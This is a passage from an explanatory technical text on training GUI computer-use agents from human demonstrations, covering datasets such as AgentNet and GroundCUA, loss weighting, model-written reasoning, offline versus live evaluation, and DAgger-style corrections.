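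AgentNet's demonstrators review their own recordings before submitting them. For each action, the tool shows a description, a short video clip and the accessibility tree. It also looks up the text of the element under each click, so a demonstrator who pressed "Save" can notice if the log has the wrong button.

Reviewers then check every task by hand and label it rejected, ok, good or excellent based on the clarity of its goal, its diversity and its complexity. These grades reflect the value of a task more than the accuracy of its individual steps, so a clear and complex task may earn a high grade even if it contains a wasted click.

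ByteDance's checks are somewhat different. Its staff verify that the recorded task can be executed, remove duplicates and have two annotators review each recording.

### Should demonstrations contain mistakes?

Researchers on many earlier projects asked demonstrators for flawless recordings. Wang and colleagues accept recordings with mistakes, so that the training data also includes examples of people recovering from them.

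In the note-taking task, the demonstrator might click "New folder" by accident, close the box that appears and then click "New note". After the recording, a language model compares the screenshots before and after each action and flags steps that were wrong or unnecessary. Training skips the click on "New folder" as an example to imitate but can still use the next step, which closes the box, so the agent practices recovering from the error without learning to make it.

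This depends on the language model finding the mistakes. If it misses one, the agent learns the wrong click as though it were correct. Wang and colleagues tested different kinds of written reasoning about errors but did not compare agents trained on recordings with and without mistakes, so the benefit of the recorded mistakes is uncertain. People also make different mistakes from agents. Someone who clicks the wrong button by accident usually notices at once, while an agent may misread an icon and carry on for many steps.

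### Experts, novices and spoken thoughts

Experts seem to be the best demonstrators because they know efficient ways to do a task. Wang and colleagues list demonstrators' lack of expertise as a limitation of AgentNet, since ordinary users may click through menus when a shortcut or a short script would be faster.

ByteDance recruited both experts and novices. The experts demonstrated complex tasks, while the novices attempted unfamiliar ones by exploring, making mistakes and searching the web for help. Agents will often encounter unfamiliar software, where the novices' behaviour may be the more useful example. ByteDance does not report separate results for the two groups.

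The word "expert" can also mislead. Nayak and colleagues describe their demonstrators as experts, and the tasks cover professional programs such as Blender, for 3D modelling, and FreeCAD, for engineering design. The annotation team was about 70 people at a data-labelling company, including quality checkers and managers. All the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree in a technical field and trained on the applications before starting. They were skilled annotators, but they did not necessarily work in fields such as engineering design.

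Even an expert's recording shows only what the person did. If a novice opens the Settings menu and closes it again, the log doesn't show whether this was an accident or a search for an option that was somewhere else. ByteDance first tried to add the reasoning after the recording, but reports that this "proved ineffective" because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking.

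It then asked annotators to think aloud while they worked. Speech recognition turned the audio into text, a language model edited it into coherent reasoning, and the software aligned each thought with the action on the screen. The language model's edits and the reasoning added in later processing make the result differ somewhat from the person's own thinking. Talking may also change how people work, since they have to slow down and justify actions they would normally perform without much thought.

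ByteDance gives no measurements from the failed pilot. Its finding also doesn't rule out that reasoning added later can help training. Wang and colleagues improved their agents with explanations that a model wrote afterward. An explanation can help an agent choose the right action even if the demonstrator never had that thought. Spoken thoughts probably matter most when the screen gives few clues to why the demonstrator acted, as when a novice searches through unfamiliar menus.

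### Screenshots or continuous video

AgentNet's training data keeps one screenshot per action and discards the video in between. Nayak and colleagues object that this loses the pointer's path and everything the screen shows between actions. They released VideoCUA, about 55 hours of video at 30 frames per second, from some 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications. Their system also logged clicks, drags, scrolls and keystrokes to the millisecond.

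Some tasks require more than one picture per action, as CC-Net's failure at "simon-says" showed. Nayak and colleagues suggest that video could also help a model learn to drag precisely, predict how a program will respond, or judge from a recording whether an attempt succeeded.

The paper does not show that training on video produces a better agent than training on screenshots, and leaves that comparison to future work. When the screen shows a static form, video at 30 frames a second consists mostly of copies of the same picture, so processing every frame would be wasteful. The 55 hours of video also average only about 20 seconds per task, so the collection provides little evidence about tasks that take half an hour.

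Recording video is easier to justify than training on it. Developers can extract screenshots from a video at any time, but they can't recover the video from a few saved screenshots. If they discover a problem with the screenshots, such as the pointer giving away the answer, they can go back to the video and choose new ones. Wang and colleagues' recorder likewise captures video so that their software can search it for the right frame.

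### GroundCUA's labelled screens

Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had already released GroundCUA, a dataset described in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*. It also covers 87 applications and comes from more than 10,000 demonstrations by annotators at a labelling company. Feizi and colleagues promised to release the videos behind GroundCUA, and Nayak and colleagues state that both datasets came from the same collection of recordings. The 450 demonstrations in UI-Vision, a benchmark for desktop agents, also came from that collection.

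Anyone adding up the available human data should therefore count these demonstrations only once. Because of the overlap, a model trained on GroundCUA will also already know most of the applications in the UI-Vision test, so its score is a weaker measure of how well it handles unfamiliar software.

GroundCUA uses the recordings to teach grounding instead of whole tasks. Annotators took 56,000 frames from just before an action, drew a box around nearly every visible element and labelled it. This produced 3.56 million labelled elements, about 64 per screen. A recorded click identifies only one element, so labelling the others teaches the model about buttons the person did not press. The average element covers 0.13% of the screen, roughly 50 by 50 pixels on an ordinary display.

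Many of these elements repeat from screen to screen. After removing near-duplicates, Feizi and colleagues had about 900,000 left. A vision-language model then turned the human labels into three kinds of instructions: direct ones such as "Click 'Save'", functional ones such as "Open a new tab", and spatial ones such as "Click the element to the left of 'Files'". Three annotators checked 100 of these instructions and found that 4% did not match their element.

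Feizi and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 700,000 instructions. On the main desktop grounding tests, these models outperformed JEDI, which was trained on 9 million examples, largely from automatically generated screens. This suggests that careful human labelling helps, although the models differ in more than their training data.

Labeling each task took 60 to 90 minutes, including quality checks, compared with about 20 seconds of video. The labels address a weakness that showed up when Nayak and colleagues tested one of Wang and colleagues' models on VideoCUA tasks. The model chose the correct action in 86% of steps, but it found the right place on the screen in only 52% of the steps that required a screen location.

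### When the agent cannot repeat the person's action

A good recording may still be useless if the agent's action space lacks an action the person took. Shaw and colleagues ran into this problem when they reused CC-Net's demonstrations to train Pix2Act. CC-Net's demonstrators had used a mouse and keyboard in real time, while Pix2Act controlled its browser through Selenium, a tool that lets programs operate web pages.

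The researchers excluded 16 of the 104 tasks because people often copied text by highlighting it and dragging it into a box, which Selenium could not reproduce. They excluded another 13 because people scrolled in several ways, using the wheel or dragging or clicking the scroll bar, that were hard to translate into equivalent scroll actions. Other tasks failed because they involved moving objects or menus that open when the pointer passes over them.

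The 59 remaining tasks had about 1.3 million demonstrations. Shaw and colleagues removed the 6% with low scores and converted 81% of the rest, leaving about a million. Well over half of CC-Net's 2.4 million demonstrations were therefore lost, mostly because of differences between the two systems rather than human failures.

The screens in the converted training examples also did not quite match those Pix2Act would receive in use, because Selenium's browser drew the same pages with slightly different fonts, sizes and positions.

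The 1,566 human demonstrations for WebShop, a simulated online shop, contained high-level commands such as "click[item]" instead of mouse positions. Shaw and colleagues translated each command into a click at the exact centre of the element, and added scrolling if the element was off the screen. The translation worked, but it could not recover where people had actually clicked. Fan and colleagues regard natural variation in where people click as useful, because it teaches a model that the whole button is clickable and not just one point.

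Pix2Act could not use the small set of demonstrations that Liu and colleagues had collected for MiniWoB++, because it contained no screenshots and not enough information to replay the tasks and capture screenshots.

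## Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations

After converting the recordings into training rows, developers can fine-tune a model on them much as they would on written chat answers. But Wang and colleagues got poor agents when they trained on the recorded actions alone. The demonstrations became much more useful after another model wrote a reason for each action, which makes it less clear how much of the agents' skill comes from the human recordings.

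### One training example

Wang and colleagues print a row from AgentNet in full. The task is to open a document named "Destination Columns-A", search Wikipedia for the first word of its second paragraph, and add the description as a footnote. By the fifth step the demonstrator has copied the word, "Travelers", and switched to a browser tab where the search box still contains "gpt" from an earlier query.

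| Part of the row | Content | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Response format and available actions | No |
| Earlier actions | Opened the document, selected "Travelers", pressed Ctrl+C, clicked the search tab | No |
| Screenshots | The screens before steps 3, 4 and 5 | No |
| Task | Find the word's meaning and add it as a footnote | No |
| Reasoning | About 300 words on progress so far, the old query and what to do next | Yes |
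| Action in words | Click the search box that contains "gpt" | Yes |
| Action as code | click(x=0.157, y=0.1229) | Yes |

The first four parts of the row are the prompt, and the last three are the answer. As with chat models, only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, and each adds the negative logarithm of its probability. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a phone agent, and *UI-Mate* (2026), on a desktop agent from Tencent, give the same rule. Leaving the earlier actions out of the loss discards little training signal, because each is normally the target in a row of its own.

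Suppose that the model gives the tokens of this response the following probabilities, which are invented, and that each digit is one token.

| Part of the response | Tokens | Probability of each token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 400 | 0.7 | 142.7 |
| Action in words | 25 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Code without the digits | 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Digits of x (1, 5, 7) | 3 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Digits of y (1, 2, 2, 9) | 4 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 4.5 |
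| Total | 442 | | 153.0 |

The seven digits determine whether the click lands on the search box, yet they supply only 5% of the loss. Most of that 5% is of little use. The last digit of x and the last two of y contribute 6.2 of the seven digits' 7.6 points, but on a 1920-by-1080 screen they can move the click by at most about 13 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. A click that far off would probably still hit a search box. The loss penalises it anyway, because it compares digits without using the box's boundaries.

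In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify this imbalance as one reason why training on long reasoning often makes an agent's grounding worse. They give extra weight to the tokens for actions and coordinates. In the example above, counting each digit five times would raise the digits' share of the loss from 5% to 21%. They also mix in training examples that give the action without any reasoning. Without its reasoning, the example above would have a loss of only 10.4, with 74% of it from the digits.

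With these changes and a later stage of reinforcement learning, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.6 percentage points higher than the model it started from on AndroidWorld, a set of live tasks on a simulated phone. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved by 12.2 points. These gains come from the whole method, so they do not measure the effect of the weighting alone.

### Adding reasons to the recordings

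Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on about 27,000 demonstrations that contained only screenshots and actions. The resulting agent completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks, and more data of this kind helped little. This is probably because a click alone reveals very little about the plan behind it. The click at (0.157, 0.1229) would be equally right for someone who wanted to correct the old query, copy it or search for something unrelated.

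They therefore used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write the missing reasons. It worked in three roles:

- As the *reflector*, it does the before-and-after comparison that flags mistaken steps, and explains what went wrong. For correct steps, it describes what changed.
- As the *generator*, it writes the reasoning for a step. Its input includes the goal, the history, earlier reflections, the screenshots and the recorded action. For mouse actions it also gets a red marker at the recorded position and an enlarged picture of the area.
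- As the *summariser*, it rewrites the demonstrator's vague description of the task to fit the recording, and scores the recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it matches the goal.

The reflector also checks the generator's text against the screenshot and the action code. If the text does not match them, the generator and reflector repeat the process. The procedure costs about 60 cents per task.

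The output has three levels. Level 1 is the action in words, followed by the code. Level 2 adds a thought before these, covering progress, possible errors, the options and the expected result. Level 3 adds a description of the screen at the start. Wang and colleagues train on all three levels and have the finished agent respond at level 2. In the history, level 1 sentences briefly describe earlier actions.

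### How much the reasoning helped

With the same number of demonstrations, the full method raised the success rate from 4.4% to 18.5%. The reasoning accounts for only part of this increase, because Wang and colleagues also changed the history format and the mixture of training data. Their ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, show the effect of the reasoning more clearly.

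| What changed | OSWorld success |
|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning without reflection, then reflective reasoning | 11.5%, 15.3% |
| Training on level 2 only, then on all three levels | 13.1%, 18.5% |
| The same agent responding at level 1, 2 or 3 | 16.9%, 18.5%, 17.6% |

Some of these differences are small for such a noisy benchmark. When the researchers tested their 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model three times with a limit of 15 steps, its scores ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. The 1.6-point gap between levels 1 and 2 could easily be due to chance. The 5.4-point gain from mixing the levels is less likely to be. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to the different connections each level teaches, from what is on the screen to a plan and from a plan to an action. Another possible cause is that the short level 1 rows make the click a larger part of the loss, as in Yang and colleagues' mixture.

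Later studies disagree about whether an agent should reason at every step. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that several models predicted phone actions more accurately with their thinking mode off. *UI-Mate* reports that its 9-billion-parameter model benefited from training on explicit reasoning, while its 27-billion-parameter model remained effective when some of the examples included no reasoning. Reasoning may help most when a model cannot yet plan a step without writing out the plan.

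Results also differ on how much history to give the model. Wang and colleagues found that three recent screenshots worked substantially better than one, while five added little and used about 3,000 more tokens. Including the full reasoning from earlier steps didn't help. In *UI-Mate*, by contrast, keeping earlier reasoning at test time raised the fine-tuned model's score by 3.4 points. Training with it added another 2.9 points on long tasks across several applications, but almost nothing on short ones. The two papers may disagree because the agent has more to remember in the long tasks, such as which file belongs to which person.

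### More demonstrations and other kinds of data

Training on more demonstrations helped once they included reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, on 7,000 Ubuntu demonstrations, and it scored 9.8% on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu. Trained on a larger set, with 10,000 demonstrations from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it scored 18.5%. Even the 7,000 demonstrations with reasoning gave a better result than a set of 27,000 without it, though here too the rest of the method differed.

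They also varied each source separately and averaged the results over three benchmarks. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu demonstrations raised performance by 72%, and going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS demonstrations raised it by 125%. These are relative gains from low starting points, equivalent to roughly 37% and 44% for each doubling of the data. Gains cannot continue at that rate for long because scores cannot exceed 100%. Agents did best on the system they had trained on, but some skill carried over, since knowing how a spreadsheet program works is useful on any operating system.

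Qu and colleagues measured the trend over a wider range. They collected more than 16,000 demonstrations in 674 Chinese phone apps and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter agent on subsets of 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 8,192, as well as on the full training set. Accuracy in predicting the next action rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations $N$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_2 N.$$

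Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of points, $b$, but requires twice as many new demonstrations as the one before. The first doubling took 16 more demonstrations and the final one took 4,096. Reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations gave better results than fine-tuning at every size, and its advantage was largest on apps missing from the training data.

Developers mix computer tasks with other training data. Wang and colleagues used three mixtures, depending on their budget and the kind of model they wanted.

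| Training plan | Starting model | Multi-step tasks | Grounding | General data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single stage on agent data | Qwen2-VL-7B | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Second of two stages | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Everything together | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The general data includes mathematics, instruction following, long documents and questions about pictures. Adding general text slightly improved the agent's performance on computer tasks. The researchers suggest that it helps the model understand instructions and generalise.

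On OSWorld-Verified, with up to 100 steps per task, the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA models scored 26.6%, 34.8% and 45.0%. The unmodified 72-billion-parameter model scored 5.0%. The largest OpenCUA model led the open systems in 2025, but in August 2026 *UI-Mate* reported 77.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Its developers used a stronger starting model, many filtered recordings of agents at work, and reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

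### Does the reasoning only justify a known answer?

The model that writes the reasoning is given the recorded action first, so it may justify the action without including the reasons that would have led someone to choose it. An agent trained on this text might learn to write fluent justifications for whatever action it is about to take.

An example that Wang and colleagues chose to illustrate error correction also illustrates this danger. The agent's reasoning helped it recover from a mistake, but had sounded just as sensible while it was making the mistake. The agent had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. At the fourth step it reached the right settings page, but it overlooked the "Developer mode" switch and decided that the online Web Store was the most logical place to go. It then went to a sign-in page, reasoning that an account would probably unlock more options.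 After realising that signing in was unnecessary, it went back, returned to the settings page at the tenth step, and found the switch.

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes an attempt to make written reasoning more trustworthy by having a strong vision-language model rewrite each step's reasoning into fixed fields. The observation describes the screen without mentioning the upcoming action. A reflection appears only when the screen conflicts with the previous plan. The plan covers the next few steps, the decision gives the action and its reason, and the memory records results and failed approaches for later steps.

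The developers then check that the decision follows from the observation and the plan, and that the action it describes exactly matches the recorded one. If the action does not match, the model writes the reasoning again.

These checks help but do not fully answer the objection. The model that writes the reasoning still has the recorded action in its input, so it can write a plan that makes the action look inevitable. Several plans could pass both checks for the same click. A stricter check would test whether a second model, given the reasoning but not the action, predicts the same click.

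*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) uses a similar idea to test trained phone agents. It checks separately whether an agent's reasoning implies the correct action and whether the agent takes the correct action. Mismatches were widespread, and agents more often reasoned correctly but acted wrongly than the reverse. Better reasoning alone would therefore leave many of these agents' errors uncorrected. *PACT* (2026) adds that making plans and actions agree more closely does not always improve an agent, because it may change a good plan to match a wrong click.

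One experiment suggests that invented reasons can be unnecessary. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) had a critic model correct an agent's actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Training on the corrected actions alone raised the agent's success rate from 24.6% to 45.7%, compared with 43.2% when the critic also rewrote the reasoning to support each correction. The 2.5-point difference is only three or four episodes in a test of this size, so the rewritten reasoning did not help but probably did little harm.

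This need not contradict the poor results from bare actions on OSWorld. ALFWorld describes situations and accepts commands in words, so an action there already makes much of its purpose clear, while a pair of screen coordinates does not. The practical case for written reasoning is therefore strongest in GUI training.

In AgentNet, people supply the actions, while Claude writes the plans, the explanations of errors and the final wording of the tasks. Training on this material is therefore partly *distillation*, meaning that a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA model also learned from 8,000 trajectories produced by OpenAI's o3 model working with a separate grounding model. Wang and colleagues did not test how the choice of the model that writes the reasoning affects the result. Their scores reflect the combined effect of human demonstrations and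 strong models, so they probably overstate what the demonstrations would achieve alone.

### Learning from mistakes in the recordings

Wang and colleagues kept recordings with mistakes, hoping that agents would learn to recover from them, but did not measure the effect of those recordings separately. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (Chandok and Park, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Chandok and Park built nine simulated tasks in which an annotator labels scientific images by clicking, and wrote programs that imitate human annotators, including their errors. In one task, the annotator moves through the layers of a three-dimensional image and marks coloured dots in order. In the training data for this task, 9.2% of the marks were mistakes followed by a click on "Undo".

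A model with 95 million parameters, trained to imitate all of these clicks, got only 1.0% of its own marks wrong. It also rarely used "Undo". That could mean it had never learned to correct errors, so the researchers placed it in situations where the previous mark was wrong. It then chose "Undo" almost every time.

Chandok and Park attribute the low error rate to a known tendency of models to reproduce rare cases less often than they appear in the training data. The mistakes were probably also scattered over many positions, while the correct clicks were close together, so the correct position remained the most probable. This would not protect against a bad habit that most demonstrators share, such as clicking through three menus when a shortcut exists.

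The result supports keeping mistakes in the training data when the recording also contains the correction, but it comes from an easy case. The errors were simulated, a single click could undo them, and the same kinds of error appeared in training and testing. The result may not apply to actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. "Undo" was also among the last skills the model learned, well after it could navigate and press ordinary buttons. Because so few actions are corrections, developers who judge training by average accuracy could stop before the model learns to make them.

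Repeated actions need different treatment because each repetition makes the model more likely to repeat the action again. Suppose a page loads slowly and the recording contains three taps on the same button, followed by a tap on "Back". Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the agent to respond to a failed tap by tapping again. The Xiaomi developers scan their training trajectories, most of which come from other agents, for such segments. They remove the repeated taps as targets but leave them in the history of later steps. The tap on "Back" remains a target, so the model learns it as the response to several failed taps. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes this as turning a harmful pattern into training for reflection.

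Wang and colleagues found the same behavior in their finished agents. When a wrong action had no visible effect, the agent often repeated it, sometimes until it ran out of steps. This is one reason why raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps helped so little. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 34.1% to 34.8%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly.

### Knowing when to stop

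Agents trained on demonstrations also stop at the wrong time. Some declare success too early, while others finish the task but keep acting until they spoil the result. Wang and colleagues measured this with AgentNetBench, a set of 100 recorded tasks held out from training. Their 7-billion-parameter model ended the task at exactly the right step in 44% of cases, and their 32-billion-parameter model did so in 56%. The model behind OpenAI's Operator, which was not trained on AgentNet, did so in 80%.

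The loss is little help to developers in dealing with premature stopping. Each successful demonstration contains one terminating action, about one in twenty of all actions, and its few tokens are a small part of a loss that also covers hundreds of tokens of reasoning. But stopping too early matters far more than its share of the loss suggests, because it can make an otherwise perfect attempt fail. Chandok and Park observed similar trouble with the "Done" button in their simulated tasks. Their model learned when to press it, lost the skill and relearned it several times during training. They suggest showing the model more examples of such critical decisions or weighting them more heavily in the loss.

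### Good next steps and unfinished tasks

Developers often test a fine-tuned agent offline. They show it a recorded screen, ask for the next action and compare its answer with the recorded action. Then they move to the next recorded screen, whatever the agent chose. The test is easy to run and repeatable, but it never shows the agent the screens that its own actions would lead to.

Offline scores can look much better than live ones. On AgentNetBench, the 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model chose an acceptable action in 75.2% of steps. In live OSWorld-Verified tasks it succeeded in 24% of cases with a limit of 15 steps. If every step had to be right and errors were independent, an agent with 75.2% accuracy would finish a task of 17.6 steps, the average in AgentNetBench, less than 1% of the time:

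$$0.752^{17.6} \approx 0.007.$$

The live result is far better than this because the benchmarks contain different tasks, some steps are easier than others, and a live agent can often recover from a mistake or take another route. The calculation still shows how hard long tasks are, since finishing 90% of them under the same assumptions would require 99.4% accuracy at each step.

Offline tests may also mark good actions as wrong. If the demonstrator clicked "Save" and the agent presses Ctrl+S, the actions do not match, although both save the file. Yang and colleagues call this *partial verifiability*, meaning that a recording can verify only one of the correct actions. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem in AgentNetBench by adding several acceptable actions for each step by hand. The ranking of models then largely agreed with their live ranking, but the 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model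 beat OpenAI's model offline, 75.2% to 73.1%, and lost to it live, 28.1% to 31.3% with a limit of 50 steps. OpenCUA had trained on tasks of the same kind with the same set of actions, which helps a model match recordings more than finish new tasks.

Qu and colleagues propose a compromise called semi-online evaluation. The screens still come from a recording, but when the agent chooses the recorded action, its own reasoning goes into the history for the next step. After a wrong choice, the test uses the recorded history instead. Across six models, step accuracy measured this way tracked live success on AndroidWorld more closely than ordinary offline accuracy did. However, the method cannot test whether an agent recovers from a mistake, because the agent never sees the screen that the mistake would have produced.

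Even live benchmarks omit some of what happens on real devices. Many commercial apps block simulated phones, according to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, so tests on simulators rarely include expired logins, payment checks or captchas. Xiaomi-GUI-0's developers therefore built a second benchmark, with 100 tasks on physical phones. The agent scored 72.0% there and 78.9% on AndroidWorld, but the two benchmarks' tasks differ too much for the gap to measure the effect of using real phones.

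A single live run can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues ran their agent based on Qwen2-VL-7B on OSWorld sixteen times, with the model set to choose the most probable token every time. It succeeded in 20.1% of tasks on one try, but solved 38.6% at least once in sixteen tries. The starting conditions differed only in small details such as the system date. Across repeated tests, an agent might reopen a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut in one run and get lost in the history menu in another. It might also change the right setting but fail to click "Save", or encounter a captcha that had not appeared before.

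The agent solved 38.6% of tasks at least once in sixteen tries. If every task had the same independent 20.1% chance of success, it would have solved about 97%. The actual figure is lower because the agent failed at most tasks every time and succeeded at others only sometimes. Further training could make success more likely on the tasks it sometimes solves. The tasks it never solved include some for which it lacks the necessary knowledge or skill. In one example from the researchers' study of errors, it did not know the spreadsheet function VLOOKUP, and in another it could not select the "2" in "H2O" precisely enough to make it a subscript.

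## Human corrections of the agent's own mistakes

Demonstrations contain only the screens that people reached, but a trained agent soon reaches others. Suppose that in the note-taking task the agent clicks "New folder" instead of "New note", and a box opens for the folder's name. If no demonstrator ever opened that box, the agent has no example of how to leave it and may well type "milk" as the name.

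Demonstrations are *off-policy* data because they come from someone else's attempts. To collect *on-policy* data, which comes from situations the current model itself reached, developers let the agent work and have people correct its actions.

### One wrong step in a long task

If errors are independent and fatal, as in the earlier AgentNetBench calculation, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes a task of $T$ steps with probability $p^T$. For the average AgentNet task of 18.6 steps,

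$$0.98^{18.6} \approx 0.687, \qquad 0.95^{18.6} \approx 0.385.$$

An agent that chooses the right action 98% of the time therefore fails nearly a third of its tasks, and one that does so 95% of the time fails more than 60%.

Neither assumption is quite true. Recoveries raise the real success rate, but errors tend to cluster, because an agent on an unfamiliar screen is more likely to make another mistake. The 98% is usually an average over screens from demonstrations, and accuracy may be much lower in the unexpected folder box.

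### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

The classical analysis of this problem comes from robotics and game playing. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that supervised learning assumes training and test cases come from the same distribution. An imitator breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next.

Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the trained policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$, measured in situations that the expert reached. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a task. The result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

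$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square appears because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Suppose an agent copies figures into a spreadsheet, one per step. At every step it has a 1% chance of switching to the wrong sheet, and once it switches, it stays there. It will make about 2.0 wrong entries on average in a task of 20 steps and 7.2 in a task of 40, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong entries. If the agent returned to the right sheet after each error, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

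The theorem gives an upper limit, and many tasks stay well below it. Ross and colleagues note that the limit is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

The growth is slower when only the final outcome counts. A failed task then has a loss of 1 however many steps went wrong, and the probability that the agent ever departs from a consistent expert is at most $T\epsilon$. For 18.6 steps and a 2% error rate, this bound is 37%, close to the 31% failure rate in the first calculation, and it holds even if errors are not independent.

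### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell proposed to move control gradually from the expert to the learner during training. One of the early methods trained a separate policy for every step of the task, which is impractical when tasks are long. Ross and colleagues then introduced a simpler algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task several times, and the developers train a first policy on these demonstrations.
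2. The current policy performs the task, including any mistakes it makes.
3. The expert looks at every situation the policy reached and states what he or she would have done there.
4. The developers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data.
5. They train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

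In the note-taking task, the agent would click "New folder" in step 2 and then get stuck in the box that opens. In step 3, the expert would label the first screen "click New note" and the second "close the box". The next policy trains on both labeled screens.

The full algorithm also lets the expert take some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that falls each round. This keeps the poor early policies from ending up in situations that a better policy would never reach. But Ross and colleagues report that the version in which the expert acts only in the first round often worked best in practice.

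Their guarantee for DAgger is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy over the situations collected in $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The quantity $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can close the folder box and carry on, $u$ is one or two steps, and the cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

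If the agent has sent an email to the wrong person, even the expert can't undo the mistake. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation. Corrections therefore help most with mistakes that someone can undo. The agent has to learn to avoid the others.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a 3D racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. A person provided the labels for the racing game, but a planning program provided them for Mario, and it can label any number of situations with almost no effort. GUI developers usually need people for this, and having someone label every screen in every round is expensive. However, a computer screen usually stays the same while the person thinks, so labels are easier to collect in a GUI than in a moving car.

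### When demonstrations alone are enough

Theorists argued in 2024 that plain imitation has a better guarantee than the quadratic bound suggests if the total reward for a task is limited and the policy is not too complicated to learn.

Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses among $N$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Take a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a task with probability $p$. The chance that it agrees with every step of $n$ complete demonstrations is $(1-p)^n$, so

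$$P(\text{some candidate this bad fits all the data}) \le N(1-p)^n \le N e^{-pn}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% shows that, with 95% confidence, every policy that fits the data departs from the expert in at most a fraction $\ln(20N)/n$ of tasks. For a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, this is 1.7%. The formula does not include the length of the task.

This is consistent with the older theorem, which takes the error per step as given. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so with the same number of demonstrations, the error per step falls as tasks get longer.

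The argument depends on several conditions:

- **Limited reward.** If a task counts only as a success or a failure, the length drops out entirely. If costs can accumulate at every step, as in the spreadsheet example, the total can still grow in proportion to $T$.
- **One policy for all steps.** With a separate policy for each step, the number of combinations $N$ would multiply with every step, and $\ln N$ would grow with $T$.
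- **A learnable expert.** The candidates have to include the expert's policy or something very close to it.
- **The usual loss.** The guarantee covers training with the logarithmic loss, the one developers already use for fine-tuning.

A consistent expert also makes learning faster. When the expert is inconsistent, the error may shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the error would take four times as many demonstrations.

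GUI agents meet some of these conditions. They use one network for every step, train with the right loss and usually aim at a single outcome. They fall short mainly on the conditions concerning the expert. AgentNet's many demonstrators had different habits and remembered things that a model given three screenshots cannot see. Longer tasks also tend to require more skills, which makes the policy harder to learn. A dataset of 20,000 recordings is small for a problem of this size, so a guarantee that holds in the limit of plentiful data is of little use to a developer who has only that many.

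The same theory shows that, without further assumptions about the policy, asking an expert for corrections gives no better guarantee than cloning. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether corrections are worth collecting for GUI agents.

### Correcting each action as it happens

ByteDance collects corrections while the agent works. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a platform that gives an annotator a task in a virtual computer or browser. At every step, the latest version of the model proposes candidate actions with its reasoning. The annotator accepts one or writes a better thought and action, and the computer carries out the chosen action. The annotator sees live video of the screen with the proposed click positions marked, and can use auto-completion when writing commands.

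ByteDance periodically replaces the model and the pool of tasks so that people spend their time on the current agent's weaknesses. A filter then sends the good trajectories to supervised fine-tuning and the weaker ones to an earlier training stage. This cycle resembles the rounds of DAgger.

ByteDance had earlier asked annotators to correct finished attempts. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* criticises that approach as inefficient because it reveals a weakness only after the task has failed. In a live session, the annotator can intervene immediately and see whether the correction worked.

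The report calls the resulting data "strictly on-policy", which seems too strong. When an annotator replaces a wrong click, the computer carries out the replacement, so the agent never reaches the screen its own click would have produced. If the annotator catches every mistake immediately, the data contains no screens produced by mistakes, such as the folder box. The sessions do cover the points where the current model goes wrong, which is their great advantage over ordinary demonstrations. But the screens come from a model and a person working together, much as in the version of DAgger where the expert takes some of the actions.

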